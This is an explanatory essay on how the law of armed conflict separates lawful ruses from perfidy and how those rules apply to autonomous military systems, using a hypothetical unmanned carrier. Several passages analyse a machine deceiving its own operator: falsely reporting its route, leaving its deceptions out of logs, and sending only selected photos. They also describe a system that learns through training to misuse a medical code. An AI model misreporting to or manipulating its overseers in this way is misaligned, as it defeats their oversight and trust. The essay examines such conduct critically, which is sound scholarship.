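# Lawful Ruses, Perfidy and Deception by Autonomous Military Systems

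## Basic terms and a running example

The law of armed conflict, the body of treaty and custom that governs conduct in war, permits most deception of the enemy. A force can hide its tanks, fake a radio network or march the wrong way for a day. Lawyers call such an act a ruse, meaning that it misleads an adversary, breaks no rule of armed conflict and does not invite trust in legal protection. Perfidy is deception that invites such trust with the intent to betray it. For example, a soldier commits perfidy if he waves a white flag to make the enemy believe that the law protects him, draws them into the open and then shoots them. The law prohibits killing, injuring or capturing people in this way. Civilians, medical services, the wounded and those who surrender have protected status, meaning that nobody may attack them, but this status gives them little protection if soldiers stop trusting the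 signs that mark it.

These rules were developed around humans deceiving other humans. An autonomous system is a machine that selects some of its own actions after activation, without a human choosing each one. It can both deceive and be deceived. Its operator is the person or command it acts for and reports to. If the machine is good at misleading people, the operator has some reason to question whether its reports are accurate.

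### The carrier

Suppose a brigade orders an unmanned ground carrier, a small tracked vehicle with a load of ammunition, to reach the northern of two river crossings before dawn. The enemy watches the roads with patrols and drones and listens for radio signals. The carrier may do any of the following:

- (a) drive first towards the southern crossing;
- (b) emit the radio traffic of a whole company, so that one vehicle sounds like a hundred soldiers or more;
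- (c) carry enemy markings;
- (d) look like a civilian lorry;
- (e) transmit a medical identification code, the electronic counterpart of a red cross on the roof, and then open fire;
- (f) tell its operator that it took a route it did not take.

The mark of a deception is its target. In (a) to (e), the mark is the enemy, either a soldier with binoculars or drone software that sorts vehicles by type. In (f), it is the brigade that sent out the carrier.

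### What counts as deception

Roboticists tend to use a very simple definition of deception. *Robots that Need to Mislead*, Arkin's short account of research funded by the US Office of Naval Research, uses one from a 1988 article by Bond and Robinson on the evolution of deception: "deception simply is a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator". Arkin notes that many other definitions exist.

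"Communication" is broad here. In Arkin's example, a squirrel normally patrols its full food caches but starts visiting empty ones when a rival turns up. The squirrel sends no signal in the ordinary sense, but its movements are a false communication, as the carrier's would be in (a).

The definition does not require the communicator to intend anything or the mark to believe anything. Most older definitions require at least one of these. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, report that psychologists broadly agree that deception means fostering or maintaining false belief in other minds, and that computer scientists had to widen this to include machines that have no beliefs as such. Almeshekah and Spafford (2014), in *Planning and Integrating Deception into Computer Security Defenses*, use a definition that requires intent,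 in which deception is an untrue perception that somebody else's actions have intentionally produced.

Biologists call the two approaches intentional and functional deception. Only the first requires a signaller that means to cause a false belief. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), a paper on how AI systems that communicate in language can misbehave, uses the functional definition. It also explains that the benefit clause separates deception from error, since an untrue signal that brings the sender no benefit is an error. Without the clause, a broken sensor's false readings would count as deception.

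Suppose the carrier's compass fails, the carrier wanders south, and the enemy rushes south to meet it. The brigade benefits, but this is an error under Bond and Robinson's definition because a failed compass does not *tend* to benefit anyone. Now suppose engineers trained the route planner on thousands of simulated missions, and it learned to drift south at the start because routes that began that way got through more often. This is deception in the functional sense, even though nobody planned a feint and the machine may hold no belief about the enemy at all. Someone who insists on intent will have trouble identifying the deceiver. This is a bigger problem for lawyers than for engineers, because intent is part of what makes an act perfidious.

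We also need to specify who benefits. In (a) to (e), the carrier and the brigade gain together, so we can treat them as one communicator. In (f), what benefits the carrier can harm the brigade. A machine "benefits" only in the sense that some quantity its designers built or trained it to increase goes up. If the carrier's score falls with every detour it reports, a false report about the route benefits the carrier in that sense but harms the brigade. *Alignment of Language Agents* suggests that designers may be able to avoid deception by choosing what counts as a benefit to the system.

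### Hiding the real and showing the false

Computer scientists have borrowed terms for the techniques of deception from J. Bowyer Bell, who studied insurgencies, and Barton Whaley, who studied surprise in war. In *Cheating and Deception*, Bell and Whaley (1982) define deception as "the advantageous distortion of perceived reality" and argue that there are only two ways to deceive: hiding the real, which they also call dissimulation, and showing the false, which they call simulation. Computer scientists often call the first "hiding the true."

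A force can hide a real movement among false ones. In 1944 General George Patton had to move the US Third Army north to relieve Bastogne, a Belgian town under German siege. His deception planners knew that the volume of radio traffic would reveal the move, so they sent movement orders to five Patton "armies", four of which did not exist. The Germans could tell that an army was moving, but not which orders were real.

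Bell and Whaley's example of showing the false comes from August 1914, when German troops attacked the Belgian fortress of Liège with six brigades, some 20,000 men, from five different corps. The Belgians took them for all five corps, about 150,000 men, and withdrew their infantry screen. In the book, the Germans deliberately used the identifying patches of five corps to pass for a much larger force. Whaley told it a little differently in a passage that appears in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Are We Deceiving Anyone* (1989). There, Belgian intelligence draws the wrong conclusion from its prisoners because the force was a mixed one, and the passage doesn't mention a German plan. If deception requires intent, whether Liège was a deception depends on which version is right. The term "false communication" doesn't fit the case well either, because the patches were genuine and only the conclusion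 the Belgians drew was false.

Hiding and showing each have three variants. Hiding can be masking (tanks in desert paint), repackaging (a warship that passes for a small freighter until its target comes close) or dazzling (as Patton's planners did). Showing can be mimicking (as at Liège), inventing (rubber tanks, dummy radio traffic) or decoying (offering a false option to draw attention from the real one). Bell and Whaley add that all showing involves some hiding. For example, when the carrier plays a company's radio traffic, it also hides the fact that only one vehicle is on the road.

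Deception does not have to be visual. Over Vietnam, American F-4 fighters used electronic disguise to pass for F-105s, slower aircraft on an ordinary bombing run, as the U.S. Naval Institute article recounts. A vehicle can also deceive through movement alone, without special equipment. Deceptive path planning means choosing a route that leads an observer to a wrong or uncertain belief about the destination, and it can take either of Bell and Whaley's forms. Driving toward the southern crossing shows the false. Taking a route between the two crossings, so that either remains plausible until late, hides the real. Liu and colleagues study the hiding form, and one of their motivating cases is a military commander who needs to conceal the purpose of troop movements.

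The scheme does not separate lawful deceptions from unlawful ones. It places painting a carrier to look like a civilian lorry close to painting it to look like a sand dune. The word "ruse" can also mislead anyone who reads both literatures, because Bell and Whaley use it for the working part of any deception, while lawyers use it only for permitted deceptions.

### Degrees of autonomy

Lethal autonomous weapons have no internationally agreed definition, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes. Much of the public debate borrows its terms from the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a policy directive issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Those terms may change. According to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days.

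The Just Security article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* summarizes the directive's three levels. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon can run the whole targeting sequence alone while a human watches and can step in. An autonomous weapon, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Academics often describe the human as "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" for operator-supervised ones.

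A machine may be able to do more than its owners let it do. Just Security's example is the defence company Anduril's Altius drone, which can carry out an entire mission by itself. In a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said that the operator still makes the final decision on whether to attack.

All of this concerns who picks the target. In most of the cases listed above, the carrier shoots at nobody, so for deception it is more useful to ask who picks the means. At one end is remote control, where a soldier steers every turn, including any turn south. With slightly more autonomy, the soldier orders a feint to the south and the carrier works out which roads to use. With more still, the brigade gives the destination and a list of permitted tricks, and the carrier chooses among them. At the far end, the only order is "northern crossing, before dawn", and the carrier works out for itself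 that driving south first improves its chances, or that looking like a civilian lorry improves them more.

The operator also knows less as the machine takes over more of the control. Under remote control (f) hardly arises, since the soldier at the controls already knows the route. When a machine chooses its own route, perhaps out of radio contact, the operator may have to rely on it to learn what happened on the way. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small drones that could adjust their flight paths even after they lost the pilot's signal.

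### What "honest with its operators" can mean

The phrase covers three demands that are easy to run together.

The simplest is true reporting, which means that the carrier correctly reports what it did and saw. Option (f) violates this. So does an incorrect position report caused by a broken sensor, but that is an error that a better sensor would fix.

Disclosure requires more than avoiding false statements. Suppose the carrier imitates a company's radio traffic, arrives on time, and files a log that records every turn and timestamp correctly but omits the broadcast. A neighbouring battalion has picked up what seems to be a company where there should be none and is asking for artillery. An operator needs to know which deceptions the machine is running, partly because friendly forces are listening too. A ban on deceiving the operator might not ensure this, because the biologists Searcy and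 Nowicki, whose definition of deception *Alignment of Language Agents* adapts, do not count withholding a signal as deception. Disclosure therefore has to be a separate duty.

The last demand is that the carrier not try to influence its operator through false impressions, including those created by true statements. Suppose the operator will call off the mission if the road looks dangerous. The carrier takes four photographs, three of an empty road and one of a patrol, and sends only the three of the empty road. The photographs are genuine, as the patches at Liège were, but the operator is wrong about the road, as the Belgians were about the Germans. Checking each statement against the facts would reveal no errors. Full operator honesty requires all three demands to be met, so that the reports leave the operator with a true picture of the machine's actions, its observations and the deceptions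 it is running.

Simple machines already deceive an adversary while keeping their operator fully informed. Almeshekah and Spafford describe a computer that receives an unauthorised request for a network port, one of the numbered channels through which programs connect. The computer answers exactly as it would answer a legitimate user, so the intruder notices nothing, and it can also alert its administrators and watch the port. But its designers wrote both behaviours in advance and knew from the start who was the intruder and who was the administrator, whereas the carrier at the far end of the scale has to work out its deceptions for itself.

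The six acts raise two questions. Which of them are lawful, and can a machine do (a) without ever doing (f)? The second is harder than it may look, because the method that makes a machine good at (a) might also work for (f). The robots that Arkin describes choose their deceptions using a model of what the deceived party can do, what it perceives, and which action will mislead it. An operator reading reports at brigade headquarters can be modelled in the same way.

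## How treaty law separates ruses from perfidy

The main treaty rule on deception in war is Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The article, published in the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (1977), bans killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. The abused trust must be a belief, invited by the deceiver, that the law of armed conflict protects the adversary or that the adversary is "obliged to accord" its protection to someone else.

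A breach of Article 37 has four elements: an act, an invitation to trust in legal protection, an intent to betray that trust, and a resulting death, injury or capture. If any element is missing, there is no such breach, though the conduct may breach another rule.

The article gives four examples of perfidy: feigning surrender or a wish to negotiate under a flag of truce, feigning wounds or sickness, feigning civilian status, and feigning protected status with the signs or uniforms of the United Nations or of states outside the war. Its examples of ruses are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation, and neither list is exhaustive.

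### The four elements

The act is usually easy to identify, as when a soldier raises a white flag or puts on a doctor's coat. It is harder to identify when the attacker only leaves an object where the enemy will see it and draw his own conclusions.

The invitation can lead an adversary to believe either that the law protects him or that it obliges him to protect someone else. Rogier Bartels (2015), in Just Security's *Killing With Military Equipment Disguised as Civilian Objects is Perfidy*, points out that the first belief hardly makes sense for a soldier, whom the enemy may attack at any time unless he is out of the fight. It could arise if one side signs a humanitarian truce in order to attack during it. Every example in the ICRC's study of customary law involves the second belief, where the adversary holds back because he thinks he is facing a medic, a civilian or someone who has surrendered.

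A soldier who surrenders sincerely, then sees a chance to escape and shoots his captor, has probably not committed perfidy, because he did not intend to betray anyone when he surrendered. Henderson, den Dulk and Lewis (2015), in *Emerging Technology and Perfidy in Armed Conflict*, note that the treaty leaves it unclear whether to judge the betrayal by what the attacker had in mind or by how the act looks from outside. The two tests rarely lead to different conclusions when a soldier uses a white flag.

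Whether an act of perfidy breaches Article 37 depends partly on its result. Price, in an article on perfidy in cyberspace, gives the example of a commander who sends a few men forward under a flag of truce purely to gain an hour. Price uses it to show that an act can fit the definition of perfidy without breaking the rule against it, since nobody is killed or captured. The act is still unlawful as a misuse of the flag. Henderson and colleagues also place outside Article 37 the use of perfidy to destroy only objects, such as an empty building or a parked car. On the plain wording, a soldier who plays dead, shoots at a passing patrol and misses has not breached the article either. *The Case for Attempted Perfidy* (2023) argues for making such failed attempts an offence.

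The deception must also cause the harm. Sean Watts, whose article *Law-of-War Perfidy* (2014) covers the rule's history and structure, suggests that a prosecutor has to prove both that the victims held back in reliance on the false status and that the attack succeeded because they did. The law professor Marty Lederman set out these two requirements in an early Just Security post. The person deceived need not be the person killed, however. Price takes an example from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations. A unit emails the enemy an offer to surrender at a certain place and then ambushes the soldiers who come to accept it. This is perfidy even if none of those soldiers knew about the email, because the email deceived whoever sent them.

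### Why the size of the lie does not matter

Whether a deception is a ruse or perfidy depends on what the deceived person is relying on, not on the size of the lie. A brigade that makes one vehicle sound like a whole company on the radio is using a ruse. Enemy soldiers who listen to the traffic are relying on their own reading of the signals, and no law guarantees that the signals are true. A man who lies still, pretends to be wounded and then kills somebody commits perfidy, because he exploits an enemy who spares the wounded as the law requires.

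The same distinction explains why a feigned retreat is lawful and a feigned surrender is not. *Ruses and Perfidy*, a textbook chapter by Solis, describes an Egyptian army that marched against the Mahdi, the leader of a revolt, in the 1880s. The Mahdi's sharpshooters pretended to retreat, drew the army in and destroyed most of it. Retreating soldiers remain lawful targets, so the pretence gave the Egyptians no legal reason to hold their fire. It only induced them to act recklessly, which Article 37 expressly allows a ruse to do.

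Price gives two purposes for the rule against perfidy. It keeps some channel of communication open between enemies, without which a war could end only when one side had destroyed the other. More importantly, it assures soldiers that nobody may lawfully exploit their restraint towards protected people. Perfidy also harms people who had no part in it, whereas an ordinary ruse mostly harms the side that believed it. Watts, whom Bartels quotes, recounts that after insurgents in Iraq had repeatedly hidden bombs in civilian cars and other everyday objects, a US aviation commander described routinely attacking planters, garbage piles and vehicles outside people's homes.

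### From the Lieber Code to 1977

Older rules drew the line somewhat differently. The *Lieber Code*, which the US War Department issued to the Union armies in 1863, allowed deception unless it broke good faith that a side had pledged in an agreement or that the law of war presumed. Another article called deception a "just and necessary means of hostility" but allowed the death penalty for "clandestine or treacherous attempts to injure an enemy", on the ground that such attempts are dangerous and hard to guard against. That reasoning has little to do with legal protection, and a well-hidden ambush is also clandestine, dangerous and hard to guard against.

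Article 23(b) of the Hague Regulations of 1907 forbids killing or wounding members of the hostile nation or army "treacherously". Unlike Lieber's wording, it does not cover attempts, and it does not define treachery. Price objects that without a definition, the boundary between ruse and crime would depend on each person's sense of fairness, which no court could enforce.

The 1977 article defined perfidy and added capture to the forbidden results. According to *Treachery and Perfidy*, an old US Army course text, the ICRC had wanted to ban perfidy whatever its result but could not win enough support. Watts sees the whole development as a loss because, in his view, states have narrowed a principle any soldier could understand into a "legal algorithm" for advisers and tribunals. He has a point about the soldier, but it is difficult to see how a court could convict anyone under the older wording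 without inventing a definition.

### Capture and the states outside the Protocol

The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. For states outside the Protocol, the Hague rule is still the written standard, and it does not mention capture. An Israeli or American unit that feigned surrender to take prisoners would not breach Article 23(b), but a British or French unit that did so would breach Article 37.

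Customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, might close the gap. Most lawyers accept that the definition in Article 37 reflects custom, but Henderson and colleagues say it is unclear whether the ban on perfidious *capture* does too. American sources differ. The army course treats Article 37(1), including the ban on capture, as customary law in the US view. The current guide for US forces is the Law of War Manual, first issued in 2015, and its section on perfidy is about perfidy used to kill or wound. The Department of Defense's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* announced a third update in July 2023 and calls the Manual authoritative legal guidance. But the American statute on military commissions, the tribunals that try captured enemies at Guantanamo Bay, makes it a crime to use perfidy in "killing, injuring, or capturing" people. An American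 commission could therefore convict an enemy fighter of a perfidious capture that the Hague rule does not forbid.

### Civil wars

The rules above concern wars between states. The treaty provisions written for civil wars do not mention perfidy. In 1995 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that the prohibition applied in civil wars too, though some commentators doubted this. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, removed much of the doubt by making treacherous killing or wounding a crime in both kinds of war.

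The two versions describe the victim slightly differently. In a war between states, the victim is someone "belonging to the hostile nation or army", a phrase from the older Hague rules. In a civil war, the victim is a "combatant adversary". According to commentary in the Case Matrix Network's legal database, the drafters used this term to mean anyone who fights for the other side, without implying that rebels have the legal status of combatants. Neither version covers using perfidy to capture someone. The court's official elements of each crime take their language from Article 37, so prosecutors must still prove that the accused invited the adversary's trust and intended to betray it.

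Lederman quotes the military lawyer Dick Jackson, who found little or no evidence of prosecutions for perfidy under international law in civil wars. He adds that fighters in such wars often wear no uniform, which makes it hard to say when one of them is *feigning* civilian status.

### Emblems, uniforms and flags

Separate rules protect particular signs, and they can be broken even if nobody is killed, injured or captured. Article 38 of the Protocol bans improper use of the red cross, the red crescent and the other emblems, signs and signals that the Geneva treaties provide for. It also bans deliberate misuse of other recognised protective signs, including the flag of truce, and any use of the UN emblem that the UN has not authorised. The word "deliberately" appears only in the part about other protective signs, so carelessness may be less of an excuse for misusing the red cross. Under Article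 18, a party may also give its medical units and transports distinctive signals, including electronic ones, which nobody may use for any other purpose.

Article 39 prohibits any use of the flags, insignia or uniforms of neutral states in an armed conflict. It also prohibits using the enemy's during an attack or "to shield, favour, protect or impede military operations", which leaves few lawful uses. The Hague Regulations forbid only "improper" use of enemy insignia, and the US Manual accordingly allows some use of them outside combat. Wearing enemy uniform is not normally perfidy, because it invites an adversary to believe that he is looking at a comrade, and the law of armed conflict does not oblige him to protect comrades from attack.

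A 2008 rescue in Colombia shows how these rules fit together. Henderson and colleagues recount that the army sent a white helicopter to recover hostages from the FARC, a rebel group, and pretended that an international humanitarian organisation was running the operation. The rebels handed over 15 hostages, and the soldiers captured two of the guards without killing anyone. President Álvaro Uribe later admitted that one soldier had worn the red cross emblem.

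Capturing those guards would have been a good example of perfidy in a war between two parties to the Protocol, but this was a civil war. The Rome Statute crime requires a death or a wound, the Hague rule applies between states and omits capture, and the customary position on capture is unsettled. The capture was therefore arguably lawful, even though it depended on an elaborate deception. But one man wore the red cross emblem on his clothing, which was a breach whether or not the rebels noticed it, because the Protocol's companion treaty for civil wars also forbids improper use of the emblem.

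Warships follow an older custom, which Article 39 leaves intact. A warship may fly a false flag, even a neutral one, as long as it lowers that flag and raises its own before opening fire. It may not pose as, among others, a hospital ship, a vessel on a humanitarian mission or a liner with civilian passengers. Attacking under cover of a fake distress call is perfidy. Suspicions of perfidy can last for decades. In 1941 the Australian cruiser *Sydney* came so close to the German raider *Kormoran* that it gave up its advantage and was sunk, and some people concluded that only German treachery could explain it. In 2009 an Australian commission examined those theories at length and found no evidence for any of them.

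Military aircraft have no such latitude. Customary law requires them to carry external marks showing their nationality and military character before they may fight in a war between states. Vehicles on land need no marking. Henderson and colleagues note that an army may drive a captured enemy tank into battle immediately, as long as it first removes the enemy's national markings. Whether the rules for ships and aircraft also apply to unmanned vehicles at sea and in the air is a question for the law on machines that deceive.

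### Weapons that look like civilian objects

Article 37 lists feigning civilian status as perfidy, but it does not specify whether this covers only people posing as civilians or also objects disguised as civilian property. The question matters for any machine without a crew, and three lawyers debated it on Just Security in March 2015.

Their starting point was the killing of Imad Mughniyah, a senior figure in the Lebanese group Hezbollah, in a Damascus car park in 2008. The *Washington Post* reported that agents of Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, hid a bomb in the spare tyre of an ordinary-looking SUV and set it off from Tel Aviv as Mughniyah walked towards the car. It reported that the United States was also involved. Bartels doubts that the law of armed conflict applied to the killing, so he argues about a hypothetical version in which two states are at war and the victim is an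 enemy soldier.

Bartels thinks that this version would be perfidy, because Article 37 refers to protection under the law of armed conflict in general, which covers civilian objects as well as civilians. He says everyone agrees that attacking from a fake ambulance is perfidy, and that an ordinary car is also a protected object, though its protection is weaker. Fitting a bomb into a car is a positive act of disguise, unlike leaving one in the street. He also cites an American charge against the al-Qaeda commander Abd al-Hadi al-Iraqi, which treated a vehicle packed with explosives as perfidious because it appeared to be civilian.

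Kevin Jon Heller's reply in Just Security, *No, Disguising Military Equipment As Civilian Objects to Help Kill Isn’t Perfidy*, argues that several lawful practices become perfidious if soldiers are entitled to assume that no civilian object will be the source of an attack. Uniformed troops could not lawfully ambush anyone from a house or throw grenades from behind a parked car. Camouflage in a village and mines under city streets would also be suspect, although treaty law allows such mines where ground fighting is under way or imminent.

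Bartels partly anticipated this in Just Security's *Killing With Military Equipment Disguised as Civilian Objects is Perfidy, Part II*, where he accepts ambushes by troops in uniform and cites an Israeli manual that distinguishes blending into natural surroundings from blending into human ones. Heller answers that the ICRC counts the natural environment as a civilian object too, so a hedge is no different from a house. Bartels's best response is that attackers weigh damage to a house, but not to a hedge, as harm to civilians.

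Both arguments go too far. Bartels says that a sniper may not, in principle, shoot from a church tower, but the rule he cites is a separate duty to keep military activity away from civilian objects, and breaching it does not make the shot perfidious. Heller treats hiding as the same thing as posing as something else. A net over a tank makes the enemy think nothing is there, whereas building the tank to look like a delivery van makes him think he sees a van, which he may not attack. The mine and the man behind the Toyota are hidden, like the tank under the net. Price cites a similar distinction for people, under which a combatant may blend into a man-made background but may not pose as a civilian in a crowd.

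Bartels and Heller both slip in describing the target's belief. Bartels rightly insists that perfidy normally means making the target think he must spare somebody else. But when he discusses the SUV, he describes a belief that the car will not attack, which concerns the target's own safety, and Heller argues against him in the same terms. Under the wording of Article 37, it is better to ask what the target refrained from doing because he thought the law required it. A man who walks past a parked car was not going to shoot at it anyway. On this reading, the Damascus bomb looks more like an ambush than perfidy, though it would still set a bad precedent for people who have to park near soldiers.

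This reading leads to a different result for the bombing of the USS *Cole*. In October 2000 two men in civilian clothes brought a small boat alongside the American destroyer in the harbour of Aden, waved to the crew and detonated a bomb that killed 17 sailors. The perfidy charge against Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, the alleged organiser, rests on the clothes, the wave and the boat. The crew could have fired on the boat as it approached if it had looked hostile. In Just Security's *Perfidy, ambush, snipers, and the COLE bombing (al Nashiri) case*, Lederman doubts that the two bombings are so different. Mughniyah also let down his guard because everything in sight looked civilian, and Lederman finds it odd that a wave from a passer-by would turn a lawful killing into a crime. He calls the question a puzzle and does not claim to solve it. His objection is serious if letting down one's guard counts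 as according protection, but the treaty's phrase seems to require more than that.

In *Appellate Exhibit 287 (Al-Nashiri)* (2014), Al-Nashiri's lawyers argued more broadly that failing to advertise hostile intent is not perfidy, and that states have also used military boats disguised as civilian craft. Jury selection began on 2 November 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *Trial of accused USS Cole attack mastermind opens at Guantanamo* (2026). Even a verdict on perfidy might not settle the point about objects, because the bombers were visible and feigned civilian status in person. Lederman also raised the prior question of whether the United States and al-Qaeda were already in an armed conflict in October 2000.

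### The carrier's options

We can now classify the options open to the unmanned carrier heading for the northern crossing. We assume a war between states in which a human commander chooses each option and human soldiers see the result.

Option (d), making the carrier look like a civilian lorry, depends most on what happens next. If the carrier only drives past a patrol and delivers its load, it kills, injures and captures nobody, and it shows no protected emblem. The brigade may later fire the ammunition at the enemy, but the disguise would hardly be the direct cause of those deaths. If the carrier instead has a gun and shoots the patrol, the soldiers will have held their fire because they thought the law protected the lorry, which puts the case closer to the *Cole* than to the car in Damascus.

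| Option | Rule | Result required for a breach | What is disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Driving first towards the southern crossing | Lawful ruse: a mock operation under Article 37(2) | None; lawful even if enemy soldiers die because of it | Nothing of substance |
| (b) Imitating a company's radio traffic | Lawful ruse: misinformation under Article 37(2), if it includes no medical, distress or surrender signals | None; lawful even if enemy soldiers die because of it | Nothing of substance |
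| (c) Carrying enemy markings | Unlawful under Article 39(2), but not normally perfidy | None; using the markings to help the operation is enough | Whether states outside the Protocol may do it away from combat |
| (d) Looking like a civilian lorry | Perfidy under Article 37(1) if feigned civilian status covers objects | A person killed, injured or captured because of the disguise | Whether objects count; whether capture counts outside the Protocol |
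| (e) Transmitting a medical code, then opening fire | Unlawful under Articles 18 and 38; also perfidy under Article 37(1) once there is a victim | None for misuse of the signal; a person killed, injured or captured for perfidy | Whether capture alone counts outside the Protocol; whether it is perfidy if only a machine receives the code |

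## Legal arguments about machines that deceive

The discussion so far has assumed that a human commander chooses each of the carrier's tricks. The law is harder to apply without that assumption. The carrier has no driver whose uniform could show that it is a military vehicle, so more depends on how the carrier looks. And if the carrier devises its own disguise, it is unclear who has the "intent to betray" that Article 37 requires.

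### Markings

Whether an unmanned machine must carry markings depends on whether it flies, floats or drives.

Aircraft face the strictest rule, the customary duty to show their nationality and military character. Henderson and colleagues think this covers unmanned aircraft too. The 1923 Hague Rules of Air Warfare, a draft that shaped custom but never became a binding treaty, apply to "all aircraft", and a 2009 expert manual on air warfare expressly includes unmanned ones. Neither makes an exception for size. But the US Air Force's Wasp III drone has a wingspan of 72 centimetres, and the DelFly Micro weighs three grams and is too small for anyone to make out a national emblem on it in flight. In 2015 armed drones were all fairly large and carried markings, so Henderson and colleagues thought it too early to say whether small armed ones would be exempt.

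*Military Markings and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2022), a post by the Polish law lecturer Mateusz Piątkowski on Articles of War, the US Military Academy's law-of-war blog, looks at how drones were marked in the war in Ukraine. Ukraine's Bayraktar TB2 and Russia's Orion carried national markings, while the smaller Russian Orlan and the commercial drones on both sides did not. Piątkowski thinks that any drone that counts as an aircraft and takes part in hostilities should meet the full definition of a military aircraft, including markings, though he allows that the interpretation may be changing.

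Watkin (2025), in *Drone Warfare*, argues that the 1923 rules no longer fit the facts. Watkin, a former Judge Advocate General of Canada, warns that if every drone is an aircraft, Ukraine may soon have an air force of millions, much of it unmarked. He suggests separating drones that carry weapons from drones that are themselves weapons. A one-way drone that explodes on its target would then be closer to a missile, and the marking rule for aircraft would not apply to it. He also finds it inconsistent that a soldier may remove the unit and nationality signs from his uniform as a lawful ruse, while the air warfare manual's commentary suggests that an unmarked aircraft may not attack at all.

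Electronic markings might solve the size problem. Piątkowski discusses a radio or radar signature identifying a drone as military, but he warns that an enemy can jam it. A signature is also useless to anyone without the right receiver. In September 2025 a US aircraft attacked an alleged drug boat in the Caribbean, reportedly with no military markings but with a transponder that broadcast its military identity. In a report carried by Airwars, several law-of-war experts said the signal did not make the aircraft lawful, because the people on the boat probably had no equipment to pick it up.

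At sea, Henderson and colleagues would give a drone controlled from a ship or aircraft the legal status of that craft. A drone that counts as a vessel in its own right would have to meet the marking requirements for vessels, which make little sense under water. *From technology to law*, an article on sea drones, argues that the treaty definition of a warship requires a crew on board, so an unmanned boat would be a weapon, similar to a naval mine or a torpedo. The US Navy's legal handbook and the 2025 Newport Manual, an expert restatement of naval law, accept remote crews, though the Newport Manual still classes the expendable explosive boats used around Ukraine as weapons.

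Whether an unmanned boat is classified as a warship or a weapon affects which deceptions are lawful. If it is a warship, it can presumably fly a false flag until it opens fire, as other warships may. If it is a weapon, that privilege seems unlikely to apply.

Land vehicles need no markings, so the carrier can lawfully drive to the crossing unmarked. Henderson and colleagues say, however, that soldiers who operate an unmanned vehicle or aircraft should wear uniform however far they are from the fighting, because they are not inside a marked aircraft that would identify them. They acknowledge the counterargument that clothes the enemy never sees can hardly invite the enemy's confidence. A civilian operator cannot commit perfidy by dressing as a civilian, because he isn't feigning anything, but he has no combatant's right to take part in the fighting.

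### Birds, fish and robots in human form

Some designers have avoided the question of markings by making drones look like animals. In December 2014 the US Navy tested GhostSwimmer, a five-foot, fish-shaped underwater drone that swims by moving its tail. Forces News describes more recent experiments with machines shaped like sharks and birds. Khomenko, in *Russia Reportedly Deploys Bird-Like Spy Drones to Outsmart Detection*, relays reports of a Russian drone in Ukraine with a beak-shaped nose and a tail like feathers.

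Henderson and colleagues see no legal bar to disguising an armed drone as a bird. Armies have used horses, dogs and pigeons for centuries, and no rule requires them to distinguish military pigeons from civilian ones. Animals have no special protection in war, so a soldier who ignores the drone because he thinks it is a bird is not giving it legal protection. The drone must carry markings if and only if other drones of its size must.

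For machines that look like fish, they use a test of deliberateness from Nils Melzer's work on targeted killing. Melzer treats the deliberate creation of good faith about legal obligations as the essence of perfidy. The test is whether someone deliberately invited confidence in a protected status or merely took advantage of the enemy's poor observation. A sailor who sees such a machine and thinks it is a harmless fish has misjudged a threat, which is the kind of mistake camouflage is meant to cause.

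The test gives a sensible answer about the fish, but deliberateness contributes less to that answer than it may seem. The engineers who gave GhostSwimmer a tail acted as deliberately as anyone who builds a tank to look like a delivery van. The two disguises differ in what they lead the enemy to believe. Even that difference is somewhat uncertain, because Henderson and colleagues concede that an animal arguably must be a military objective before anyone may attack it, and the same is true of a parked car. A bird disguise is easier to defend than a van disguise because respect for the law isn't what keeps soldiers from shooting at birds. If it were, killing them with a bird-shaped drone would be much closer to perfidy.

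Watkin takes a similar view of the narrower question of formal status in a later article. He sees no reason why using a properly marked drone should be perfidious merely because a civilian commands it, since the criteria for a "military aircraft" do not determine whether anyone acted treacherously.

Henderson and colleagues propose a legal reform that would require a ground robot with a broadly human form to wear a distinctive emblem visible at a distance, such as the uniform of the force that deploys it. Without one, the robot would endanger civilians, because an enemy who has met such a machine has reason to shoot at the next human figure without a uniform. The proposal applies whatever the designer intended, because the danger to civilians is the same.

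It is unclear why the reform should cover only human-shaped machines. A carrier built on the chassis of a commercial lorry endangers lorry drivers in the same way, yet Henderson and colleagues would require no marking on it. Red Hot Cyber's *China calls for ethical and legal review of military humanoid robots* (2025) reports that writers in the Chinese military's official newspaper also want special regulation of humanoid combat robots, though mainly because they fear indiscriminate killing.

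### Whose intent

Suppose a brigade orders an armed autonomous carrier to reach the northern crossing before dawn and specifies nothing else. In training, the carrier has learned that vehicles draw less fire when they transmit a code identifying them as medical. It transmits the code, an enemy patrol holds its fire, and the carrier shoots two of the soldiers. The intent to betray is the only one of the four elements of perfidy that is in doubt.

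Lawyers often have to infer intent even when humans make every decision. Just Security's 2026 analysis of the Caribbean strike concludes that no armed conflict existed and that the strike was unlawful anyway. It adds that using the plain aircraft would probably not have been perfidious even in a war, because US forces could sink such boats at will and had no need to trick the crew. This reasoning infers intent from military advantage, which does not work for the carrier. The carrier transmits the code because doing so brings an advantage, and the training records may even show the size of that advantage, but possibly no human ever sought it.

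The approach closest to the treaty looks for bad faith in the people who made or directed the system. In Articles of War's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei limit their definition of perfidy to deliberate bad faith attributable to a system's human designers or operators. They exclude tactics that a learning system discovers without anyone's foresight, and acknowledge that a state could therefore claim the deception was an unforeseen byproduct of learning. To rebut that claim, investigators would probably need forensic access to the system and some knowledge of earlier design choices, and a state at war is unlikely to give its enemy either. This approach also gives developers a reason not to look too closely at what training has produced.

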